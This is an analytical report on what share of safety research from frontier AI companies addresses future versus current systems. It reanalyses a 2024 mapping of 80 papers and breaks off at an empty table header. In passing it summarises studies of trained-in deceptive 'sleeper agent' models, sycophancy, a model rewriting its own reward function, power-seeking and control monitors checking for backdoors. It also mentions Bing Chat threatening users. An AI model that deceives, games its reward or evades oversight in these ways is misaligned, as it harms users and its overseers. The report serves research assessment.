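# How much published safety research from frontier AI developers concerns future systems, and how much concerns current models

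## The question and the line between the two kinds of problem

AI safety research is technical work that tries to find, prevent and limit harmful or unintended behaviour in AI systems. Some of it is published by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. This report covers four of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some of their papers deal with current-model problems, which are failures or misuse that people had already seen in AI systems in use when the paper appeared. Others deal with future-system problems, which are failures that nobody had yet seen in use but that researchers expect from more capable systems. None of the counts of safety research described here sorts papers into these two kinds. In the best-documented set of company papers, 80 from January 2022 to July 2024, the share of future-system work varies greatly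 with the sorting rule.

The future-system share, the percentage of a set of safety papers that address problems of future systems, is of most practical use to funders. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected the 80 papers in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* largely with funders in mind. A foundation or government that ignores what the companies will do anyway may fund the same work twice, and it might do better to back approaches the companies are not pursuing. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour techniques that bring benefits soon. They argue that most of the danger from power-seeking (an AI system gathering money, access or other resources as a means to some further goal) lies with more advanced systems, so a company that works on it now gains less reputation than it would by fixing the faults of existing models. If they are right, outside money is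 least likely to duplicate company work when it goes to future-system problems. The future-system share would be a first check on this argument.

The figure also matters to critics of safety research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe what they call the distraction argument, that a preoccupation with improbable catastrophes draws talent, money and attention away from people whom existing systems already harm. Besides its moral part, the argument has a factual premise about where the effort goes, which for the companies' published research means the share that concerns future systems.

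### Kinds of safety research

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI's customers were already using. They first had about 40 contractors write examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, they trained the first model further to maximise the reward model's score. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original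 GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks where the answer had to stay within a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. They showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

RLHF needs raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge unaided. One idea is debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, studies another, in which a much less capable model supervises a more capable one. Delaney and colleagues say this arrangement simulates a future in which humans and weaker AIs have to evaluate superhuman models. They put RLHF and scalable oversight in a single category, which they note ranges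 from methods ready for use to others that still need years of research.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Delaney and colleagues use Templeton and colleagues (2024) as their example. That team found "features" inside a medium-sized language model that correspond to concepts such as unsafe code, bias and deception. Turning particular features up or down changed the model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues claimed only that the approach might plausibly become useful for safety.

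A model organism of misalignment is a model that researchers give a harmful tendency so they can study it, much as biologists work on mice when they cannot experiment on people. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to be deceptive and found that the models generally stayed deceptive after safety training.

Safety evaluations test a model for dangerous abilities or harmful tendencies, a distinction drawn by Shevlane and colleagues (2023). A test of ability might check whether a system can help design a biological weapon or copy itself to another server. A test of tendency checks whether the system would use such abilities to cause harm, for instance because it pursues a goal that its users never intended.

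Pre-deployment and post-deployment research differ in timing, not method. Pre-deployment research studies a model before its release, as in a safety evaluation between training and launch. Post-deployment research studies a model's behaviour and effects in use. For example, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) examine "deployment corrections", measures that reduce the risks of systems already on the market. This distinction is separate from the one between current-model and future-system problems, though the two are easily confused. Pre-deployment research can address a fault that users already know from the previous model. Ouyang and colleagues did something close to this when they trained new models to remedy the faults of GPT-3.

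### The line from 2016 to 2022

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set much of the field's technical agenda, does not draw a line between the problems of current models and those of future systems. At the time, public discussion of AI accidents focused on superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. Amodei, Olah and their colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought such scenarios were unnecessary and likely to produce imprecise speculation. They proposed to treat an accident as something that can happen with ordinary machine learning, when a system built for a task its designer had in mind produces harmful and unexpected results.

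"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates its five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase because the direct route is faster, which is a negative side effect. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision, which is reward hacking. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but asking the owners about every object is impractical. This is the problem of scalable oversight. Safe exploration means trying out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Distributional shift occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those of its training. For example, habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

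Amodei and colleagues picked these problems because researchers could start experiments on them at once. They also expected the problems to matter more as AI systems became more complex and autonomous. Each problem therefore concerns both current and future systems by design. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) gives a real-world case for each of three definitions. A reader who knows only that a paper is about reward hacking cannot tell whether the researchers were worried about a product or about a system that did not exist.

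The terms used to count this research have also changed in meaning. In 2016, the difficulty in scalable oversight was mainly cost. A person could tell whether a robot had acted correctly, but checking often enough was too expensive. Eight years later, Delaney and colleagues still include cost, but their first concern is that people may not understand the outputs they are supposed to judge. Cost affects any developer who pays raters, but the problem of understanding outputs gets worse as models improve, which is why papers on scalable oversight so often concern future systems.

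By 2020 the usual vocabulary was "near-term" and "long-term", and researchers applied it to one another as well as to their subjects. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected that the two words run together four separate distinctions:

- capabilities: whether research concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects far in the future;
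- certainty: whether the issues are well understood or speculative;
- extremity: whether the researcher looks at impacts of every size or gives priority to the very large ones.

All four are matters of degree. They argue that the first two are different things "long-term" might mean, while the other two are better seen as motives for choosing a topic. They also point out that existing definitions switch from one dimension to another. A 2017 career guide by Miles Brundage, for instance, defines near-term issues by time, as those society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced.

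This confusion can easily lead a field with only two categories to overlook the long-term impacts of current capabilities. For example, existing applications that rely on large amounts of data may be changing privacy norms for decades to come. The confusion also makes people misunderstand each other's arguments. Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI should be taken seriously as a threat. Oren Etzioni responded with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and how tractable the problem is today.

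They were writing about the wider field of AI ethics and society, but their criticism applies just as strongly to counts of technical papers. Anyone counting papers has to choose one dimension and keep to it. The line between current-model and future-system problems here depends mostly on capabilities, and partly on certainty, since people can be sure of a failure they have already seen. It doesn't depend on how extreme the harm is or how long the effects last. If a chatbot in use today had helped somebody towards a mass killing, research on that failure would be current-model research. The objection to binary sorting still holds, because capabilities form a spectrum. The line used here falls at the systems in use on the day the paper appears.

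In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) first sorted papers by citation. They used a map maintained by their employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which groups scientific publications that cite one another into clusters. They found 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5 per cent contained one of their keywords, such as "adversarial example", "human feedback" or "corrigibility". They kept 13 after reading titles, then eight after reading a random sample of titles and abstracts from each. Those eight clusters contained 15,197 papers.

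Three of the eight clusters, with 6,154 papers, concern robustness, a system's ability to cope with unusual or hostile inputs. Two concern interpretability (5,004 papers), and three concern reward learning (4,039), in which a system works out from human behaviour or feedback what it should aim for. One cluster, almost entirely about inputs altered to make a model fail, accounts for 4,406 papers, or 29 per cent of the total. AI clusters as a whole contain some 1.9 million papers, which suggests that safety makes up less than 1 per cent of AI research.

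These are topics, and it is not possible to tell from a topic alone which failure a researcher had in mind. Toner and Acharya had this problem with reward learning. They knew of people in the area who cared about the difficulty of specifying goals for AI systems, but much of the work they read seemed to have other purposes, such as making robots respond better to individual users. Even relevance to safety was hard to judge. For one reward-learning cluster, the share of relevant papers is given as 81 per cent in the main text of their brief and 56 per cent in the appendix.

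They also found a ninth cluster, on "AI risks and futures", which they kept apart because most of it was not technical. It holds 1,268 papers. The work these papers cite most is Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular forecast of machine intelligence overtaking human intelligence. The second most cited is "Concrete Problems", which was an attempt to get away from scenarios of that sort. Citation links are poor evidence of the problem a paper addresses, so the split between this cluster and the other eight does not reliably separate research on future systems from research on current ones.

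The share of safety research that concerns future systems also depends on how the whole field is defined, because the definition sets the denominator. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at the same centre, found no authoritative definition of AI safety research and wrote its own, which staff refined over several rounds of labelling articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* later counted about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, roughly double the earlier total. The comparison is loose because the periods differ, but the later count includes algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which the three areas of the 2022 brief leave out.

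The more recent studies that come closest to drawing this line sort papers by something else. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to label 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, and classed 44.6 per cent as pure safety, 45.9 per cent as pure ethics and the rest as mixed. Their safety figure would be a poor estimate of the share of research that concerns future systems. Although they describe safety as centred on scaled intelligence and existential risk, and ethics as focused on present harms, their account of the safety tradition also includes robustness and the security of present-day systems, so a paper on defending today's chatbots against abuse can count as safety. They also leave out preprints, which researchers post online without peer review, and a good deal of new safety research appears only in that form.

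Two studies by the same researchers give different impressions of how much safety research concerns future systems. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers by type of risk and were struck by the amount of work on immediate, practical concerns with existing systems. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers. They also warned that dividing problems into near-term and long-term ones may oversimplify the field. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers and called the safety side primarily "anticipatory". These conclusions need not conflict. The later collection adds preprints and work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and almost any technical field will seem forward-looking next to one that has spent years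 documenting injustice. Still, the material overlaps, and a reader could cite the first study as support for a low share of research on future systems and the second for a high one.

### A rule with two questions

The following discussion uses its own rule rather than one from these studies. The rule consists of two questions about each paper.

1. Had people seen the failure in systems in use when the paper appeared?
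2. Do the authors state that they mean their result for more capable systems?

A paper counts as current-model if the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no, and as future-system if the answers are reversed. A paper with two yeses counts as both, and one with two noes stays unsorted. Some papers will have two noes. For example, an interpretability paper may explain a computation without addressing a particular failure, and an evaluation may test for a dangerous ability, find that the model lacks it, and make no claim about later models. The first question applies as of a specific date, so a paper's classification doesn't change if the failure later appears in products, as several failures have.

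The model used in an experiment is a poor test of whether a paper concerns current or future systems, because every experiment has to run on a model that already exists. Burns and colleagues had to use existing language models for both the weak supervisor and the strong pupil, and Hubinger and colleagues could only train existing models to deceive. This test would count every experimental paper as work on current models, and only theory and essays could count as work on future systems. It would misclassify model organisms, which researchers build because the system they worry about is not available to study.

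The opposite shortcut, counting any result that *could* help with more capable systems, would make nearly everything future-system research. Delaney and colleagues concede that any work that makes an AI system follow human intentions more closely might reduce power-seeking. The second question therefore depends on what the authors state, which a reader can check, rather than on what their work might one day be useful for.

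InstructGPT addresses failures already present in language models, which invented facts, produced toxic text and ignored instructions. On the second question, Ouyang and colleagues describe their approach as improving current systems "instead of focusing abstractly on aligning AI systems that don't yet exist", and they count it as a disadvantage that they do not directly face the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. That makes the paper current-model. But in the same passage they call RLHF an important building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. They also welcome the method's low cost, because a costly method might tempt developers of future, highly capable systems to do without it. A generous reader could take these remarks as a yes to the second question and count the paper as both.

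The stricter reading seems better. An author can add a remark about more powerful systems in one sentence, and if any such remark were enough to satisfy the question, it would separate very few papers. But two careful people could still sort this paper differently, and it is one of the most prominent in the literature.

The second question has a clear answer for *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, at least as Delaney and colleagues describe it, because the whole set-up stands in for the supervision of superhuman models. The answer to the first question depends on how the failure is described. If the failure is that a supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises, nobody had seen it in general-purpose AI systems in use by December 2023, and the paper is future-system. If the failure is that people approve of outputs they cannot properly check, it was already familiar, and the paper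 would count as both. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had reported two months earlier that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written wrong answer to a correct one. Any failure counts as current if it is described loosely enough, so the first question has to describe the failure as narrowly as the paper does, which makes *Weak-to-Strong* future-system.

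"Sleeper Agents" raises the same difficulty with the word "deception". Chatbots in use by 2024 misled people, for instance by claiming to share the user's stated opinions, and Delaney and colleagues list this among existing examples of deceptive behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues studied a narrower kind of deception, which researchers had deliberately trained into a model and which survived later attempts to remove it. Delaney and colleagues present model organisms as a way to study properties that may emerge only in models more capable than any that existed then. On their account the answers are no and yes, and the paper is future-system. This classification is less certain than the previous one, because the second answer depends more on the general purpose of model organisms than on anything specific to this paper.

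The sycophancy paper, by contrast, concerns current models. Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants on four kinds of free-form writing task and found that all five consistently told users what they wanted to hear. In existing data on human preferences, they found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. They also found that optimising a model's outputs against a preference model, a stand-in for human raters, sometimes sacrificed truthfulness. The answer to the first question is therefore yes, and the abstract contains no claim about more capable systems.

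An abstract is weak evidence for that second no. The authors show that human approval can reward error, which is the problem scalable oversight is meant to address, and a sentence in the body of the paper making that connection could move it to "both". For most papers in a large set, nobody reads the body. Delaney and colleagues assigned their 80 papers to categories from titles and abstracts, and someone who applies the two questions to the same material will miss any later discussion of more capable systems.

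## The 2024 mapping of papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Delaney and colleagues carried out their study at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, which published it in September 2024. They chose Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as arguably the leading developers of advanced AI, based on their training runs, citations and chatbots. They acknowledge in a footnote that Meta, Microsoft and the parts of Google outside DeepMind would also qualify by some of these standards. The set of papers includes none from Meta, so its counts cover at most three of the four frontier developers.

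### The definition of safe AI development

Delaney and colleagues counted research on "safe AI development", which they define as developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident. This is broader than alignment, which usually means making a system act as its developer intends. For example, it includes research on preventing a model that works as intended from helping a criminal.

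The mapping excludes three neighbouring fields. The first is the repair of systems already in use, the "deployment corrections" mentioned earlier. The second is technical AI governance, which uses technical tools to support rules and oversight, for instance by making a dangerous model harder to steal. The third is systemic safety, which changes the surroundings of AI systems rather than the systems themselves, such as by using AI to strengthen computer networks against AI-enabled attacks.

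Delaney and colleagues limit their mapping to large-scale risks, which excludes more work than one might expect. Unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model lose particular knowledge, first attracted interest because European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased. AI companies have published on that problem, but Delaney and colleagues don't count such papers because they consider them less relevant to large-scale risks. They do count work on making a model forget how to design a bioweapon. Similarly, they mention a large body of tests for stereotypes, hate speech and leaks of private information, but their evaluations category covers only large-scale risks.

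The mapping selects papers by what Prunkl and Whittlestone call extremity, but this also affects the balance between current and future systems. It leaves out research on failures people have already seen, such as chatbots leaking personal details or repeating stereotypes, and on repairs to deployed systems. That research mostly concerns current models, so the 80 papers probably lean further towards future systems than the companies' published safety work as a whole.

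### The search

Delaney and colleagues included only papers that were relevant to safe AI development, dated from January 2022 to July 2024, and had a strong link to one of the companies. A link counted as strong if the company had published the research on its website or the first author gave the company as an affiliation.

The researchers went through the posts on the three companies' websites by hand, looking for links to relevant research. They also wrote a program to search arXiv, where machine learning researchers commonly post preprints. It collected papers from the months the mapping covered that had certain safety-related terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. The researchers then reviewed the results themselves, judging relevance from the title and abstract and reading further when they were unsure.

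The first-author rule can make a large difference. A paper with a university student as first author and several DeepMind co-authors enters the set only if DeepMind's website links to it. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a separate count of conference papers, finds 42 safety papers from Google DeepMind when it credits each paper to the organisation that led the work, and 107 when any affiliation is enough. That count covers different papers, and "led the work" is a little different from "first author", but a rule of this kind can exclude more than half of the papers to which a company's staff contributed. The stricter rule may still be better for showing what a company chooses to start, because the looser one also includes papers on which company researchers mentored or assisted people elsewhere.

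Google had two separate AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, until it merged them into Google DeepMind in April 2023. Delaney and colleagues count only DeepMind's papers before the merger and the combined group's papers afterwards. They therefore exclude a safety paper by a Google Brain researcher in 2022, but could include a similar paper by the same person in 2024. Anyone comparing the early and late parts of the window would have to allow for this change.

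### The categories and the counts

Delaney and colleagues drew up 11 categories from existing research agendas and conversations with experts. Their sources included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the clusters of Toner and Acharya. They set the categories before counting papers, so it was possible for a category to contain none, and two of the 11 were empty.

The researchers put each paper in the one category that fit it best. They also used a language model, GPT-4o, but their two accounts of how they used it differ slightly. In the study, they report sorting the papers by hand, then using the model as a check and changing some of their decisions. In a later online discussion, Delaney said that they had reviewed the model's categories and changed them where necessary, which suggests that the model went first. The order could matter, since a person who sees a plausible label may be slow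 to reject it. In both accounts the researchers made the final decisions, and they did overrule the model. For instance, it provisionally put a paper on "prover-verifier games" under interpretability, and they moved it to human feedback.

These are the corrected counts from Delaney and colleagues:

| Category | Aim of the research | Papers |
|---|---|---:|
| Enhancing human feedback | Make better use of human preferences in training, including where people struggle to judge the outputs | 31 |
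| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a system reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Find out whether a model has dangerous abilities or harmful tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Understand, measure and reduce a system's pursuit of money, access or other resources | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make a system report its beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
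| Safety by design | Find ways of building AI that are safer from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Give a model a harmful tendency in order to study it | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned | 0 |
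| **Total** | | **80** |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers, or 62.5 per cent. Robustness and evaluations bring the total to 69, leaving 11 papers across the other seven categories. With so few papers, reclassifying one can substantially change a category's count. For example, Denison and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function. Delaney and colleagues discuss it under power-seeking but note that it overlaps with model organisms. Moving one such paper to model organisms would double that category's count from one to two.

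Counting each paper in only one category also lowers some of the smaller totals. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability could help establish whether a model is being honest, but they give it its own section because researchers usually discuss it separately. A paper that locates a model's internal representation of deception would therefore count under interpretability, not honest AI. Honest AI was the best fit for three papers, but others may also be relevant to honesty.

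Delaney and colleagues use the category "safety by design" for alternatives to deep learning, the method of training large networks of simple units that produced today's leading models. They describe efforts to build systems with a mathematical proof that the risk stays below a set threshold, and to model an AI closely on the human brain. One of the two papers in the category, "Discovering Agents" (2022) by Kenton and colleagues, has the more modest aim of defining terms such as "agency" precisely. This could help safety indirectly, because clearer concepts might one day let people design AI systems on firmer principles.

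The count of zero for control is partly a matter of wording. Control means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is inclined to act against its developer's wishes. In a scheme by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), a highly capable model writes code, and a weaker model that the developers can assume to be safe checks it for backdoors, which are hidden openings that would let the stronger model or someone else in later. Delaney and colleagues knew of no other paper presented as work on control. They also note that the scheme resembles earlier methods in which models help people evaluate other models, which they classify under human feedback. A company could therefore have done technically similar work without adding a paper to the control row.

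### The correction and the split by company

The first version of the study included only 61 papers because faulty code had wrongly excluded relevant papers from arXiv. Delaney and colleagues apologised and replaced it with a corrected version, finalised on 25 September 2024, which included 80. The first version had missed nearly a quarter of the papers they considered relevant.

The corrected version seems to contain a figure left over from the earlier one. Delaney and colleagues write that Anthropic produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, but the section's heading gives the total as 19. The most likely explanation is that 17 was the old total and nobody updated the sentence. If so, interpretability fell from 28 per cent of the papers in the earlier version to 24 per cent in the corrected one, because most of the added papers were on other topics.

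The figure of "12 out of 17" is therefore unreliable, but Anthropic still accounts for most of the papers on interpretability, the second-largest category in the table. If two papers joined the category and none left it, Anthropic has between 12 and 14 of the 19, or 63 to 74 per cent, and the other two companies have only five to seven between them over two and a half years. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the attention to interpretability may owe more to Anthropic's values and history than to anything AI companies have in common.

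Two of the small categories, unlearning and model organisms, may also each contain papers from only one company. Delaney and colleagues cite two publications as recent company work on unlearning, both from DeepMind, and these are probably the two in the table. They credit Anthropic researchers with pioneering model organisms, and the one paper in that category is most likely "Sleeper Agents". The table combines some very different research programmes, so it does not describe a typical AI company.

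### Papers the search missed

The table shows no papers on multi-agent safety, though DeepMind had previously worked in this area. Multi-agent safety deals with harm that arises between AI systems, such as a collision between self-driving cars that fail to cooperate, or pricing algorithms that gradually begin to collude. DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and had developed "Melting Pot", a suite of tests for tendencies such as cooperation among several agents.

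Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the zero understates what the companies do. The search missed the relevant papers because the first author worked elsewhere, DeepMind's website didn't link to the paper, or the title lacked the right words. A search for safety terms would be unlikely to find "Melting Pot 2.0", for example. The original "Melting Pot" paper, from 2021, came out before the period the search covered.

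Better search terms might not have settled the matter, however. In another footnote, Delaney and colleagues give "Melting Pot 2.0" as an example of research on multi-agent interactions in general, and say they found nothing in scope that was specifically about safety. DeepMind's multi-agent team doesn't describe its work in terms of safety either. So even if their search had found the paper, Delaney and colleagues would have had to decide whether a test of cooperation is safety research when its authors don't call it that. Reasonable people could decide either way, and the decision would determine whether the row's count was zero.

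A second gap emerged in a reply to *IAPS*, a short post by Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) recommending the study to readers of the online forum LessWrong. Arthur Conmy, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote that the data missed about half of the team's output in the period. He listed three missing papers, then two more that would count under a looser standard. He argued that Delaney and colleagues had been just as loose with human feedback, accepting almost any paper on later-stage training that mentioned "aligning" something.

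Adding all five papers would bring interpretability to 24 out of 85, or 28 per cent, and cut Anthropic's share of the category to between 50 and 58 per cent. The effect would be modest for the study as a whole but considerable for Google DeepMind, which has at most seven interpretability papers in the existing count if the reasoning above is right. The complaint about human feedback could matter more, because that category holds 39 per cent of the papers. A narrower definition would shrink it, though Conmy did not say by how much.

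Delaney answered that most of the missing papers had not appeared in either search because their titles lacked the keywords and the company's website did not link to them. He called this a limitation but declined to add them, because doing so would be ad hoc and inconsistent between companies. That seems right for a comparison, since adding papers in response to complaints would most benefit the companies whose employees read LessWrong. However, it leaves the totals too low.

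Conmy and Delaney also disagreed about what counts as a paper. Anthropic publishes "Circuits Updates", collections of shorter interpretability results, and its website links to them as papers, so Delaney and colleagues counted them. Conmy pointed to two uncounted blog posts by his own team that he thought were of comparable standard. Delaney preferred to accept each company's own use of the word. This spares the researchers from judging individual cases, but it lets a company raise its count by calling more of its work papers.

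### The use of the counts, and a plan to score papers

In December 2024, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* drew on the mapping when assessing how six AI developers planned to keep very advanced systems safe and under human control. A panel of experts graded the companies in several areas. In this one, which the index calls "existential safety strategy", Anthropic received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and OpenAI a D−, while Meta, x.AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI all received an F. Safety research was one of several indicators in that area. The mapping does not cover Meta, x.AI or Zhipu AI, so Meta's F must rest on other evidence, not on a count of its papers.

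Several people in the LessWrong discussion doubted that counting papers was very useful for judging research. One commenter took the small total as strong evidence that most safety research comes from outside the leading companies. When Stein-Perlman asked how that followed, the commenter guessed at how many papers other people had published in the same period. Ryan Greenblatt, the first author of the control paper, thought that outside research had probably produced more progress on safety, but said that counting papers was not a good way to find out. Stein-Perlman had made a similar point in the post, writing that a count doesn't measure the quality of the papers and sometimes leaves out valuable work that never became a paper.

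He then compiled his own list of safety research that frontier AI companies published in 2023 and 2024. He started partly from the data of Delaney and colleagues, who also helped him find papers, but he was more selective and focused on existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Unlike them, he included work other than papers. He mostly left out collaborations between companies and outside researchers and had no clear, consistent rule for what to include, both of which he admitted were serious faults. He called the spreadsheet unreliable. It is useful for finding individual pieces of research, but its proportions would reflect his interests as much as the companies'.

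He had hoped to have safety researchers score each paper, so that he could compare the quality of the companies' research as well as the quantity. He gave up the plan, at least for the time being, mainly because he expected trouble finding people willing to do the scoring. Using the scores to compare companies would also have been difficult. He thought a smaller company deserved more credit for the same amount of research, but found the companies' size too hard to measure. He also thought that most of the credit for good papers belonged to the researchers who wrote them, while a company contributed salaries and access to powerful models.

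## How the future-system share of the 2024 papers changes with the sorting rule

The percentages below are calculated from the counts published by Delaney and colleagues, who did not calculate a future-system share themselves. Each category is counted as either wholly about future systems or not about them at all, which is cruder than asking the two questions of every paper. The first row of the table includes the three categories with the strongest case for being about future systems, and each later row adds one more.

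| Categories counted as future-system | Papers | Share of the 80 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Power-seeking, model organisms and safety by design | 6 | 7.5% |
| The above and honest AI | 9 | 11% |
| The above and mechanistic interpretability | 28 | 35% |
| The above and human feedback | 59 | 74% |
| The above and safety evaluations | 68 | 85% |

The future-system share of the 80 papers ranges from 7.5 per cent to 85 per cent, depending on which categories count. Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 62 papers added between the first row and the last, or 62.5 of the 77.5 percentage points. The figures in the middle rows also depend on the order in which the categories are added. If human feedback came before interpretability, the third row would show 40 papers (50 per cent) instead of 28 (35 per cent).

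### What each step assumes

There is a good case for putting power-seeking in the first row. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues knew of few real-world examples, though some controlled experiments had shown the potential for it. They suggest that AI systems may not yet have been advanced enough to pursue complex strategies over long periods. Model organisms belong in that row too, because researchers build them to display traits that might emerge only in more capable models.

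The case for including safety by design is weaker. Delaney and colleagues describe its approaches as speculative, longer-term bets that are unlikely to make current or near-future systems more useful. That description concerns when the work might produce results, not which failure it addresses. "Discovering Agents", which tries to define agency precisely, may not address any particular failure. Without it, the first row would have five papers and a share of 6.25 per cent.

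Honest AI could be added to the future-system group because honest systems would make it easier to detect harmful goals and plans in highly capable models. But current chatbots already state falsehoods, and Delaney and colleagues expect companies to want honesty partly because it would make products more dependable. They also discuss work by Lanham and colleagues (2023) on whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning that produced its answer, a question that applies to any model that shows its reasoning, including those already in use. Misclassifying the category would change the future-system share by less than four points.

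Counting interpretability papers as future-system research adds almost 24 percentage points to the share. The argument for counting them is that better tools might eventually reveal such things as a model's goals or whether it is deceiving people. Researchers could also use the tools to check whether a model still had power-seeking tendencies after safety training. The experiments' use of current models is a weak reason to exclude the papers, since all experiments use current models.

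A more serious problem is that an interpretability paper need not concern any particular failure. For example, Bills and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons do in GPT-2, a much older model. Such explanations might help somebody find a fault in a current product or a hidden goal in a later one. The features that Templeton and colleagues found include bias and unsafe code, which users had already encountered, and power-seeking, which they mostly had not. Delaney and colleagues also see more immediate uses for interpretability, such as complying with rules that require explainable decisions and designing more useful models. Some of the 19 papers probably count as future-system research and others don't, so both 11 and 35 per cent are likely to be wrong.

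Safety evaluations add a further 11 points. A test of whether a model can copy itself to another server measures an ability that would matter most in later systems. The three companies have also published policies for monitoring such dangers as their models become more capable. But developers also use evaluations to decide whether a current model is safe enough to release, and the European Union's AI Act requires them for some general-purpose systems. A new paper on the same test would also move to the current-model group once people had misused a deployed model in that way.

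The last row still leaves out robustness and unlearning, which have 12 papers between them. Robustness research deals with many familiar failures, such as facial recognition being less accurate for groups under-represented in its training data, and Microsoft's Bing Chat threatening users soon after its launch. Delaney and colleagues also give future-system reasons for both areas. Robust models could resist attacks from other AI systems, which matters if developers rely on one AI to supervise another. Unlearning might remove what a model knows about its own training and oversight, making it harder for a power-seeking model to plan against its supervisors. Accepting these reasons for all 12 papers would raise the share from 85 per cent, which already reflects a generous rule, to 100 per cent.

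### Inside the human-feedback category

Counting human feedback as future-system research adds 39 points to the share, more than any other category. In their summary table, Delaney and colleagues describe the category as training advanced models "in cases where people might struggle to give adequate feedback", which sounds like a problem of future systems. Their main text, however, begins with RLHF, which they say has proven effective for current systems. Someone who relied on the table would probably count all 31 papers, but the main text gives reason to leave many of them out.

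RLHF has moved from research on future systems towards research on current models. Delaney and colleagues say that researchers first developed it as a safety technique. Ouyang and colleagues recount that the early experiments involved simulated robots and Atari games. By 2022, Ouyang and colleagues were mainly using prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's trial interface. They considered it especially important to prevent unwanted behaviour in models that hundreds of applications already used.

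Debate and a related proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, are at the other end of the category. In the second method, a person works with many copies of a trusted, moderately capable AI, and developers train a more powerful system to imitate the whole team, then repeat the process with the new system. Delaney and colleagues consider both methods too early in their development to help with deployed systems. However, the works they cite on these methods date from 2018, four years before the period they mapped. The citations therefore show that the category can include such research, but not that any of the 31 papers contains it.

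Delaney and colleagues discuss five publications from the period that appear to meet their criteria and fit this category. On their descriptions, the two questions sort them as follows:

- InstructGPT is current-model on the stricter reading.
- "Constitutional AI" (Bai and colleagues, 2022), in which a model judges outputs against a written set of principles, is current-model or both. The method helps stop chatbots giving offensive replies, but it also reduces the need for human judgement, which may matter more as systems improve.
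- *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is future-system.
- "Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight" (Bowman and colleagues, 2022) is probably future-system. Delaney and colleagues cite it for the growing difficulty of judging outputs that people may not fully understand.
- "Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations" (Perez and colleagues, 2022) stays unsorted. The description mentions one language model evaluating another, but no particular failure.

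The five papers are illustrations, and people tend to choose illustrations for their variety, so the proportions among them are not a reliable guide to all 31 papers in the category. The rest may also include more current-model work, since Delaney and colleagues think companies will favour methods that are ready for use. Arthur Conmy, commenting on Stein-Perlman's post, said the category was too loosely defined. If he was right, it may contain a good deal of ordinary product improvement.

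The next table shows how the total would change under different hypothetical splits of the human-feedback papers. It counts the nine papers from the second row of the first table as future-system and leaves out papers on evaluations, robustness and unlearning.

| Human-feedback papers counted as future-system | Share without interpretability | Share with all interpretability papers |
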